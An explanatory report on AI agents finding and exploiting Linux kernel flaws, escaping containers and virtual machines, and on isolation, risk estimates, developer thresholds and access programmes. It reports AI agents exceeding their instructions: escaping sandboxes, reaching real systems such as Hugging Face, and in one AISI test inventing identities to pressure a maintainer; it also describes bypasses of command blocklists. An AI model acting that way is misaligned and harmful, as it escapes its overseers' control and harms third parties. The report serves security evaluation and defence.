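OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an earlier version of the method. Aardvark, an agent that OpenAI announced in October 2025 and now calls Codex Security, reads a project's source code and works out what the software has to protect. It then checks each new code change for flaws. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox and drafts a patch to fix it. A person reviews the patch and decides whether to use it.

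The sandbox stage is there because a language model can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist. If the software misbehaves when the agent runs its test, that is evidence beyond the model's own description.

The kernel project has similar stages, plus one in which agents build exploits. Help Net Security reports that the early stages produced more candidates than OpenAI's researchers could sort through by hand, so they added this stage to identify the serious ones. A working root exploit shows that a candidate is a serious flaw.

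| Stage | Who does it | Result in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which code to audit | Agents | 5,034 targets, about 7% of the kernel's code |
| Looking for flaws | Agents | 2,308 candidates |
| Triggering each candidate | Agents | 1,724 reproduced |
| Building exploits | Agents | 1,169 working root exploits, covering 948 distinct flaws |
| Writing patches | Agents | A draft for each of the 948 flaws |
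| Reviewing exploits, patches and severity ratings | Security researchers | Hundreds of reports sent to the maintainers so far |

People did more than the last row suggests. They chose the Linux kernel, designed the stages and wrote the agents' instructions, including advice on how to write a good patch. They also corrected the process after 20 of 200 exploits in an early run used the wrong flaw. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* calls the system autonomous, which is fair only for the work between the start of a run and the review.

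### From 2,308 candidates to 948 flaws

OpenAI ran the agents against the latest kernel, on machines with an ordinary desktop system and its standard protections switched on. These conditions were harder than in ExploitGym's main runs, which had the protections switched off.

The agents took 12 hours to produce the 2,308 candidates, and other agents reproduced 74.7% of them within 30 hours. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, only 3% of the remaining 584, or about 18 candidates, came from incorrect analysis by the model. That number is remarkably low but uncertain, because it is hard to tell why a suspected flaw failed to appear. The flaw may need unusual hardware or timing, or it may not exist.

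The agents then tried to exploit the most promising reproduced flaws. They produced 1,169 root exploits and 291 demonstrations of information leaks, in which a program can read data that the kernel should keep from it. If each root exploit came from a separate finding, the agents turned 68% of the reproduced findings into root access. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 did this for only 11% of the kernel flaws.

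The two percentages measure different things, though. OpenAI's agents looked only at code that an ordinary user's programs can reach, and they focused on the flaws that seemed most useful to an attacker. ExploitGym gave every agent the same list, which includes flaws that may be impossible to exploit. OpenAI also used a newer model. The 68% is therefore weak evidence of how the new model would do on a list of flaws chosen by someone else.

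OpenAI counted 948 flaws from 1,169 exploits after removing 221 exploits that it traced to a flaw already on the list. The total depends on how one decides whether two flaws are the same. For example, a mistake that a programmer copied into five places could count as one flaw or five. The kernel's maintainers might arrive at a somewhat different total.

There is some outside confirmation that the flaws are real. By the time OpenAI had finished its scan and manual analysis, 61 of the 948 had a fix in the main version of the kernel, another 43 had a fix in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299. If these groups don't overlap, they total 403 flaws, or 43%. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) puts this analysis at about 30 hours, but Help Net Security gives 10 days. Ten days is more likely, because the 30 hours match the time the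 agents took to reproduce the candidates.

Infobae also reports that the maintainers made this progress on their own, before OpenAI had sent its reports. If so, other people had found many of the same flaws at about the same time, which makes the agents' findings more likely to be real but less likely to be new. Some of the public discussions may have started before the run, in which case an agent with internet access could have read them. For the other 545 flaws, the evidence is OpenAI's own testing and review. A fix by the maintainers would confirm that a flaw exists, but not that it gives an attacker root.

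OpenAI produced 948 draft patches, which the maintainers can accept, change or reject, although several headlines said it had "patched" 948 flaws. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), the company believes that AI-written patches can be correct when human experts guide the revisions.

### What each exploit cost

The October run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, the fees that customers pay to use a model through their own software. That is about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws (OpenAI rounds down to $1,279). In July, OpenAI spent $513,690 on a run with GPT-5.6 Sol that produced 166 root exploits, or about $3,095 each.

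| Run | API cost | Root exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | $513,690 | 166 | $3,095 |
| October 2026, unreleased model | $1,213,430 | 948 | $1,280 |
| Adapted kernelCTF system | $32,936 | 21 | $1,568 |

The averages include the unsuccessful work within each run, such as candidates that the agents never reproduced. They exclude the costs of system developers' salaries, earlier trial runs, model training and human review. If a reviewer spent one hour on each of the 948 flaws, the review would take one person about 24 working weeks and, at an assumed $100 an hour, add $100 to the cost of each flaw. A full working day per flaw would add $800, bringing the total to about $2,080 per flaw. OpenAI's figures also exclude the time maintainers spend reading the reports.

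Infobae reports that OpenAI regards its costs as an upper limit because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper. That may be true of the API fees, but the reported costs leave out most of the other expenses, so they aren't an upper limit on what the whole project cost.

The $1,280 is also not the price of a single exploit. Someone who needed only one could stop after the first success, which might come early or late. They would also first have to build a similar system and get access to a model this good.

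Between July and October, the number of exploits rose 5.7-fold while the API bill rose 2.4-fold. OpenAI presents its results under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities". That is probably true, but these two runs can't show how much of the increase came from the model, because the budget was larger and the kernel had changed. Infobae mentions three months of work to harden the code between the runs, which should have made October's task more difficult. However, some flaws from July may still have been open in October, and OpenAI may have improved the agents' instructions and tools.

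At July's cost per exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced about 392 exploits with October's budget. The actual number would probably have been lower, because the easiest flaws tend to be found first. So the larger budget is unlikely to explain the whole increase. To separate the model's effect from that of the other changes, researchers would need to run GPT-5.6 Sol again on October's kernel, with the same instructions, targets and budget.

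Earlier, in June, OpenAI had reported 24 root exploits for Linux from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. The rise from 24 to 166 to 948 within five months can't substitute for a series of tests under fixed conditions, because a count of exploits depends heavily on how much code the agents searched and for how long.

### The run on a hardened kernel

Because an ordinary desktop system exposes a lot of the kernel to its users, OpenAI also tested its agents on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF system, where the kernel has extra defences and exposes less code to attack. In 112 hours, the agents produced 21 root exploits and 25 demonstrations of information leaks.

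The October run found 948 exploits and the run on the hardened system found 21, but the October run had about 37 times the budget. The cost per exploit was only 23% higher on the hardened system, which suggests that hardening slowed the agents less than the raw counts imply. This is uncertain, because a short run may find mostly the easiest flaws, and the cost per exploit on the hardened system might have risen sharply if OpenAI had continued.

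Google's programme had accepted 26 zero-day root exploits from human and other participants in 2026, so OpenAI's 21 in under five days is impressive. The two numbers aren't equivalent, though, because Google has confirmed the 26 and has not accepted OpenAI's 21. OpenAI also worked on its own adapted copy of the system, and other participants may have already submitted some of the flaws it found.

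OpenAI estimates that the 21 exploits would have earned about $1.5 million in rewards and describes the project as profitable on that basis. It also values the 948 desktop exploits using past hacking contest prizes, at about $19 million based on Pwn2Own's $20,000 each and about $66 million based on TyphoonPWN's $70,000. These figures illustrate well how much skilled labour an exploit used to take, but they are poor estimates of value because contests buy a handful of exploits a year, and no organiser would keep paying those prices if hundreds arrived at once.

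### Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic claimed a similar jump in ability for Claude Mythos Preview. Its most specific evidence concerns a set of flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mozilla fixed them in the browser's next version. Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control over the program 29 more times.

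The comparison is better controlled than OpenAI's because both models worked on the same flaws in the same version of Firefox. It also separates exploitation from discovery, since the models were given the flaws. But the 181 successes count attempts, not distinct flaws, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 948. The model may have exploited a few flaws many times. Anthropic describes the results as exploits for the JavaScript shell, a tool that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Taking over a complete browser would require getting past further barriers.

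Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench, and its large lead over Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, make the general claim believable.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote Linux kernel exploits that give an ordinary user root access. The model also found a number of memory flaws in the kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. But even after several thousand scans, it could not turn these into a remote attack because of the kernel's layers of defence. Counting the flaws it found would therefore overstate its ability to exploit them.

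### How much was the model's work?

When a company announces that its AI found a kernel flaw, the AI may have searched the whole kernel unaided, or an expert may have pointed it at a suspicious page of code. A less skilled person would get the same result only in the first case. The companies that publish these cases usually sell the model or a security product built on it, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize the model's role.

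In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Heelan describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw he had found by hand in the kernel's file-sharing code. During the tests, o3 reported a different flaw that nobody had known about. However, Heelan had chosen the code and already knew that this part of the kernel had problems. He concluded that such models make experts more productive rather than redundant, and that o3 had a reasonable chance of helping with problems that fit into fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

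OpenAI's October run covered about 2.8 million lines, which seems far beyond that limit, but agents had first divided the code into 5,034 targets averaging about 560 lines each. Heelan had chosen his targets himself. Some of the progress since 2025 may therefore come from better ways of dividing up the work, as well as from better models. Giving the October model the whole kernel and a one-line request would help to show how much each contributed.

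*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports on a conference talk by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. He had used Claude Code to find several kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, one of which had gone unnoticed for 23 years. Carlini said he had never found a flaw of this kind before. This is useful evidence of the model's contribution because it compares the same expert with and without the model. But we don't know how hard he had looked for such flaws in earlier years, and he works for the company that makes the model.

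The best-known case from 2026 is Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account become root on most Linux systems. According to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, one public exploit worked on four widely used versions of Linux. The flaw is especially dangerous for services that run many customers' containers on one kernel, and for sandboxes where AI agents run code. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, an intruder who becomes root is confined to that machine, though the fix is still necessary. Bugcrowd lists only certain platforms as unaffected, such as the isolation tools Firecracker and gVisor.

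Bugcrowd credits the discovery to Xint Code, an AI system made by the security company Theori, and says it took about an hour and a single prompt. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* also reports about an hour, but says Xint Code pointed a language model at the kernel. The difference in wording matters because a security product's instructions and tools may contain a good deal of its makers' expertise.

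The phrase "a single prompt" doesn't show how much human help the AI had, because one sentence can ask for any flaw in the kernel or name the part that an expert already suspects. The hour may cover only the one successful run, after many that failed. The AI, Theori's staff or both could have produced the exploit. Copy Fail is solid evidence that AI tools can help specialists find a serious kernel flaw quickly. To show that a beginner could have done the same, someone would have to repeat the search with a prompt that contains no hints.

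Readers can't always check how much a model contributed. STAR Labs, a security company whose researchers specialise in exploits, reported work on a kernel flaw with AI help but didn't name the model or publish a record of the interaction. The model may have done most of the work or very little of it, so the case can't support a claim about any particular model.

OpenAI's project has explicit stages, which leaves less doubt about who did what. The company examined a sample of 166 exploits and found 10 exploitation techniques that its researchers had never seen. It showed them to outside experts, who didn't know them either. This is one of the few parts of the project that people outside OpenAI have checked, although the company has withheld the technical details. It is not certain which model invented the techniques, because July's run with GPT-5.6 Sol also produced exactly 166 exploits. If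 the sample was that set, the older model invented them, and they are not evidence of what the newer model can do.

Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to the Indian Express. The number it classed as high-risk rose from 131 to more than 350. AI tools are a likely cause, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said they have "almost certainly" increased the discovery of zero-days. But the totals don't show how much of the increase came from AI. They cover all software and everyone who reports flaws, and they can also rise because more people are looking.

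Anyone who wants to rely on a claimed discovery should ask for the full instructions given to the model, who chose the code and why, how many runs and false reports came before the success, and who wrote the exploit. If the developer won't publish these, an independent reviewer could examine them privately. A better check is to run the same model several times on the unpatched software, with general instructions written by someone who doesn't know where the flaw is. This works only if the model's training data ends before the flaw became public.

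### How this evidence compares with a benchmark

Research on real software avoids some of the main weaknesses of benchmarks. The targets are systems that people use, with their normal defences. A previously unknown flaw has no published solution for the agent to memorise, and nobody planted it or told the agent that it was there. One confirmed case of an agent finding and exploiting a new kernel flaw is better evidence of that ability than any score on known flaws.

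These projects are much worse than benchmarks for measuring how often an agent succeeds. A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so every failure can be counted, but nobody knows how many flaws there are to find in real software. OpenAI's 948 could be nearly all the kernel flaws that give an ordinary user root, or a small part of them.

Running the search twice would give a rough idea. If the first run finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m of them are the same, an estimate of the total N is:

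N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose a second run also found 948 flaws, and 700 of them were on the first list. The estimated total would be about 1,280, so each run would have found roughly three quarters of the flaws. If only 300 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 3,000. This method, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two runs are independent. Two runs of the same model would tend to find the same easy flaws, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. A second run with a different company's model would be more informative.

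Companies also choose which projects to publish, so OpenAI and Anthropic can run their models on many programs and write about only those with striking results. The Linux and Firefox results don't show how often the same models found nothing in other software. TechRadar says that OpenAI's report reads like marketing for a model the company had not yet released or named, but that the results deserve attention anyway.

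Outsiders also cannot repeat the October run because the model is unreleased. They could use the same target, since old versions of the kernel remain available. But as fixes and discussions of the flaws become public, later models may learn about them in training, and a repeat would then measure something closer to memory than the ability to find flaws. An independent check is best done soon after the run, by testers with access to the same model and a sealed list of the flaws it found.

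## What a score says about real-world risk

OpenAI's kernel project shows that agents can turn unknown flaws into root access, but gaining root on a test machine harms nobody. An escape or privilege escalation does real damage only if five conditions are met. A person or agent must be trying to get past the barrier (the motive) and must already be able to run programs on the machine (the foothold). The machine must have a weakness, the exploit must work despite the mitigations, and the attack must go unnoticed until it is too late to stop. The table shows how the tests treat each condition and how the conditions differ between two common worries.

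| Link | In most of these tests | Outside attacker using a model | Agent in its own container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Supplied by the instructions | Present | Uncertain |
| Foothold | Given | Has to be won | Given, because running code is the agent's job |
| Weakness | Planted or chosen | Depends on the victim | Depends on the company running the agent |
| Working exploit | Measured | Needed | Needed, unless the agent already has the access it wants |
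| No detection | Assumed | Depends on the victim | Depends on the company's monitoring |

The chain can be written as a product of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(M) × P(F | M) × P(W | M, F) × P(E | M, F, W) × P(U | M, F, W, E)

The letters stand for motive, foothold, weakness, exploit and undetected, and the bar means "given that". A test such as SandboxEscapeBench sets every term except the exploit term to 1, so its score estimates only that term. ExploitGym's main results don't fully capture even that term, because few of its kernel exploits still worked when rerun with mitigations on. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading their scores as the likelihood of a complete breach in a defended production system.

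For known flaws, how promptly a company installs fixes can easily matter more than which model attacks it. In SandboxEscapeBench, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13% of its attempts at published flaws, and Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger budget, succeeded in 74%. Suppose one company installs fixes so promptly that it has a usable published flaw only 1% of the time, while a slower company has one 50% of the time. If a motivated agent attacks at a random moment and nobody is watching, the formula gives the prompt company a risk of about 0.7% from Mythos Preview and the slower company a risk of 6.5% from the older, weaker Opus 4.5.

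This reasoning fails for an agent that can find zero-days. A fully patched machine probably still has unpublished flaws, so whether a weakness counts as "present" depends partly on who is looking for it.

### An outside attacker with a model

For an outside attacker, privilege escalation comes midway through an attack. The tests start after the attacker has got in, so they don't measure whether a model could get in by guessing a password, writing a convincing phishing email or taking over a web server. An attacker must also get hold of a capable model and get past its safeguards.

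The most direct effect of better models may be faster attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours, attack many victims at once and combine several lesser flaws into a serious breach. A local privilege escalation flaw is well suited to such a combination. Attackers can use it only once they have a foothold on the system, so administrators may treat it as less urgent than a flaw in a public website.

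Fixes can also be slow to arrive. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports a warning from the AI security company Depthfirst that the major Linux distributors are well behind in passing kernel fixes to users. Depthfirst said a container escape flaw it had disclosed in August 2026 was still open in the latest version of Ubuntu at the time of the warning. If exploits take hours and fixes take weeks, even a careful administrator is exposed for most of those weeks.

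A high score doesn't show how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Every weakness in SandboxEscapeBench had a public exploit, so a skilled attacker could have exploited it without AI. The model might save that attacker an hour, but it might let a beginner carry out an attack they couldn't have managed before. None of the four benchmarks includes the experiment needed to measure this difference, in which people of different skill levels attack the same machines with and without the model.

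The tests also don't show whether the victim would notice an attack, and real defenders may miss much of what happens. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests. Of the affected organisations it managed to contact, two hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they are a reason not to assume that monitoring will stop an attack. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said after the incidents of summer 2026 that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

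### An agent that goes beyond its instructions

When a company runs an agent in a container, the foothold is certain and the motive is the hardest link to estimate. The available figures differ enormously:

- Rashidi cites research in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions.
- AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that in 10 of those runs, or 8%, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on one of its maintainers.
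- Anthropic's three cases came from a review of more than 141,000 test runs, according to SC Media, which is about 0.002%.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted and what the agents could do. AISI deliberately switched on internet access and switched off some safety filters. Anthropic counted only cases in which a model reached a real system, which an agent in a properly closed environment can't do, whatever it attempts. None of the three figures measures the chance that a coding agent doing ordinary work will attack its container. To estimate that, a company would have to review its own agents' records.

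An outside attacker can also supply the motive through hostile text and gain a foothold without breaking in. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes such text as the main threat to coding tools.

An agent may not need to escape to cause harm. The agents in AISI's incident never left their virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes agents with passwords and keys readable in plain text and unrestricted network connections. An agent that holds the password to a customer database can leak the data from inside a container it can't escape. So a company can't conclude from a low escape score that an agent is safe to deploy. It also has to check what the agent can legitimately access.

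### Do containers still count as a security boundary?

According to Cybernews, Depthfirst warns that "containers are no longer a security boundary." The company argues that AI is finding flaws in the shared kernel faster than distributors can deliver fixes. It advises moving untrusted programs to microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly.

Depthfirst, which sells AI security products, counts 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. But the kernel's maintainers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that could affect security, and most of these bugs don't offer a way out of a container. For example, the security company XBOW used its AI system to find a kernel flaw that, according to Cybernews, an attacker can use only with the right to administer the network. Many privileged containers have that right, but a tightly configured container doesn't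 need it.

The idea that containers are a weak boundary also predates current models. In *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security*, the security blogger raesene (2022) quotes Microsoft's position that only hypervisor-isolated containers provide a security boundary on Windows. MITRE's *MID-015*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, gives the usual reason, which is that a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor.

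An essay on longform.social argues that the slogan "not a boundary" means containers are weaker than virtual machines, not that securing them is pointless, as people conclude. According to the essay, Docker's default settings don't isolate programs that need protection from each other, but a hardened configuration does. The essay also lists three flaws that left even correctly configured containers vulnerable, which weakens its case a little.

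Red Hat, which sells a container platform, has published evidence that hardening blocks some kernel exploits and not others. In *Fragnesia and friends*, a standard mitigation stopped the last step of a kernel exploit even after the tester had weakened several other protections. In *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an employee who tried to break out of a container with a different kernel flaw concluded that the default controls probably wouldn't stop the attack. Nobody can tell in advance whether hardening will block an exploit of the next flaw.

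Neither side disputes that a virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, but they disagree about whether a hardened container is enough. That depends on what runs inside it. A hardened container is often enough for a company's own well-tested software. Given the SandboxEscapeBench results, though, a container is a poor choice as the only barrier around a strong agent that reads untrusted text and can run any command.

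### Official advice on isolation

The NCSC's minimum is a hypervisor with a container inside it, as set out in guidance from 2022 and 2024 that Marchand and colleagues cite. The NCSC cautions there that ordinary container software is generally not a strong boundary on its own. The inner container removes network access and other rights that the program doesn't need, and an intruder must get through it before attacking the hypervisor.

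In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice on AI agents, with formal guidance to follow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, higher-risk agents should run in robust sandboxes, with short-lived passwords and with network connections blocked by default where possible. The NCSC warns that agents may find configuration weaknesses or flaws in these controls and escape, and it tells organisations to make sure they can stop an agent immediately.

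NVIDIA's security testers treat network restrictions and limits on where an agent can write files as mandatory, but only recommend separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's. Their later post includes Docker among its examples of a hardened sandbox. These priorities are defensible if hostile text is the main worry, because blocking the network stops most data theft without a hypervisor. They are harder to defend if the agent can exploit kernels.

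For tests of dangerous abilities, the advice is stricter. AISI offers a tool for strong virtual machine isolation in high-risk evaluations and a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. Three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They recommend single-use machines, a short list of permitted connections routed through a monitored gateway, and decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that monitoring, shutdown and containment all work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments* adds that testers should rehearse an emergency shutdown and shouldn't rely only on instructions or the model's own safeguards. A client could reasonably copy these points into a contract.

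### How common are the tested misconfigurations?

The strongest models escape from badly configured containers almost every time, so the risk depends heavily on how many containers are badly configured. Marchand and colleagues chose tasks partly by how common the weaknesses were in security advisories and vulnerability databases. They also write that the easiest tasks match mistakes found in developers' tools, improvised test setups and fast-moving prototypes. That is plausible, but an advisory only shows that a mistake happens, without measuring what share of containers have it.

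NVIDIA's testers assessed multiple agents over six months and kept finding the same four problems: too many people could use the agent, the agent could run any code, its network access was unrestricted, and it could read secrets in plain text. They give no counts, and the agents aren't a random sample.

Rashidi's survey includes one real measurement, but it covers a different control, the lists of forbidden commands that some developers use to try to restrain an agent. A research project called ShellSieve collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub, used a language model to suggest ways around them, and tested the suggestions in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. Some of the lists may be examples that nobody uses, but the result suggests that home-made restrictions are often weak.

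Without relying on a survey, a company can count how many of its own containers can control Docker, have nearly all of root's powers or can write to the host's files. This count directly estimates how common these weaknesses are in its systems, and it will usually be cheaper than testing an agent. For these mistakes it is also more useful, because the outcome of the agent test is already known.

### What a virtual machine costs, and what it leaves exposed

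Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a guide for developers, says that the slowdown from full virtualisation is usually modest compared with the time it takes to call the language model. It gives no measurements, but the claim makes sense because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. IsolateGPT, a system in Rashidi's survey that separates an AI assistant's third-party components from one another, added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tried. This separation is different from virtualisation, so the figure is only a loose guide. Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so buyers lack good figures for either overhead or strength.

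The inconvenience of a sandbox may matter more than the lost speed. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product on separate infrastructure, in containers with gVisor, a layer that stands in for much of the kernel. The files disappear after each session, and the agent can't reach anything on the user's computer. The company says this keeps the possible damage minimal but also limits what Claude can do. A developer who wants help with a large project on their laptop would have to copy it into the sandbox first.

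A virtual machine doesn't guarantee containment either. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. It escaped three times, first using recently published flaws in the host's kernel. After he installed every available update, it used public flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached the distributor's packages, or that nobody had labelled as security problems. He then rebuilt the virtualisation software from its newest source code, and the agent found several zero-days.

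The experiment involved one model and one machine, so it shows that an escape is possible but not how often one would happen. According to CyberInsider, the agent had a clear goal and could download software, read source code, build tools and do research. It worked for hours. MicroVMs imitate fewer hardware devices than the software in this test, so they may be harder to escape. But people also find flaws in the foundations both share, such as KVM, the part of Linux that runs many cloud providers' virtual machines. Cybernews mentions a researcher who found four flaws in KVM and a $250,000 reward for one critical flaw.

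Isolation can also fail at the connections that people leave open. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026 after exploiting a zero-day in the server that fetched software packages for them. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. The zero-day counts against this claim, although tighter network separation might have limited the damage. He also argues, rightly, that buyers can't tell good sandboxes from bad ones. He recommends a published scale that scores seven layers of a sandbox separately, including the network and the handling of passwords, from 0 for no enforcement to 4 for the strongest. Buyers would then notice when a strong virtual machine had a weakly guarded network.

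### From scores to developers' thresholds

AI developers use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. A model reaches the Critical level if, given tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems that people actually use, and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical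 also needs them during development.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September 2026. Of the results OpenAI published for Astra, the most relevant to the first definition is the model's use of two zero-days during a test on recent V8 flaws. V8 is hardened and very widely used, and memorised exploits can't explain these successes. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence because that benchmark supplies the flaw. Neither result covers "many" critical systems, so outsiders would need results on other kinds of software to judge the designation. The 948 kernel exploits don't help because they came from a different, unreleased model.

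Anthropic has treated cyber capability less formally. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set thresholds for help with weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyber operations. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, and mentioned giving different users different levels of access as a possible response. Having no fixed threshold lets the company use its judgement when benchmarks go out of date within months, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has followed its own policy.

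Strong privilege escalation and escape results could be enough on their own to show that a model has reached some of these levels, but weak results could not show that it hasn't. If a model repeatedly found unknown kernel flaws and used them to gain root access on an up-to-date system, with no expert steering it, that would be strong grounds for the High level, because the second route to High requires little more. A perfect score on SandboxEscapeBench would not be enough, since every weakness there is already known. For Critical, even excellent kernel results would not cover other critical systems or the rest of a complete attack, such as getting in and staying hidden.

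A low score can't show that a model is low-risk, because the model might be poor at kernel exploits and still very good at breaking into company networks, where one stolen password can be more useful to an attacker than root access on a single machine. The developer would need results from several kinds of test, including simulated networks with active defenders, before concluding that a model was below either level.

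### How long a restriction helps

A developer can restrict its own model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A restriction therefore works only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 estimated that open models were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones. That estimate is for general ability, and the gap for exploitation may be longer or shorter.

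With a gap of that size, a restriction that begins when the first capable model is ready provides perhaps four to eight months of protection. That is long enough to install a backlog of kernel fixes, but it may be too short for a large company to move all its agents from plain containers to virtual machines.

The gap also differs between the abilities in these tests. Open-weight models from 2025 can already exploit many misconfigurations, so restricting a new model does not stop attackers from using those older models to do so. For kernel exploits, a restriction still had some value in the first half of 2026, when the open-weight GLM-5.1 solved none of ExploitGym's kernel tasks. But GLM-5.1 ran in a scaffold made for another company's models, so its score may make the gap look wider than it was.

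Further training can also shorten the gap. Normann and colleagues showed this for misconfigurations by cheaply training a small model. Kernel exploits are much harder, so training for them would probably cost more. To estimate how long a restriction will last, a developer should therefore test the best open-weight model after someone has trained it for the task, and repeat the test every few months.

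## Deciding who gets the models and what is published

While a model is restricted, its developer has to decide whom to exempt. Someone who wants to fix a kernel flaw and someone who wants to exploit it may send the model the same request, so OpenAI and Anthropic check the person as well as the request.

### Who can use the models with fewer safeguards

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and announced further tiers later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. The table gives both companies' terms as of late November and early December 2026.

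| Tier | Who can apply | What changes | Building exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but not on the newest ones | Not an intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, and access to models made for security work | Allowed on authorised systems |
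| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on recent models, including Claude Mythos, for defensive work | Not included, though users may validate flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Fewer blocks on authorised attacks | Allowed on authorised systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Adds tests of critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques | Allowed on authorised systems |

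For Red Team Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks a testing firm for proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for a published vulnerability. A small firm that has neither can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and can show a redacted report or a client's reference. OpenAI gives less specific criteria: the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risks. It warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access.

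Approved users still face some safeguards. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage in every tier, and normally keeps records so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI warns that the model may still refuse approved users' requests, and that the filters around it may block them. A score obtained through one of these programmes may therefore understate what the model can do, so a test report should name the tier.

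The terms also limit what the buyer of a test can see. A firm that uses Claude under the programme to test a client's systems needs separate approval for outside work, and Anthropic lets the client see only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. A transcript of a failed run probably counts as raw output, so the client may be unable to read the records that show whether the model lacked the skill or gave up. The client could instead have its own security team apply and run the agent. Both programmes are meant for securing systems, and neither lists measuring a model's ability among its uses, so anyone who wants to run a benchmark should get the developer's written agreement first.

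Independent researchers can apply only for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. OpenAI requires a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, and Anthropic requires photo ID. People who study privilege escalation usually prove that a kernel flaw gives root by writing an exploit that does so. On these tiers, they can use the models to check a suspected flaw, but they get less help writing the exploit than approved companies do. OpenAI has made some individual exceptions for Daybreak Red, but nobody can apply for one.

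Defenders can also be denied access because of where they work. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model or compel the organisation to give access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

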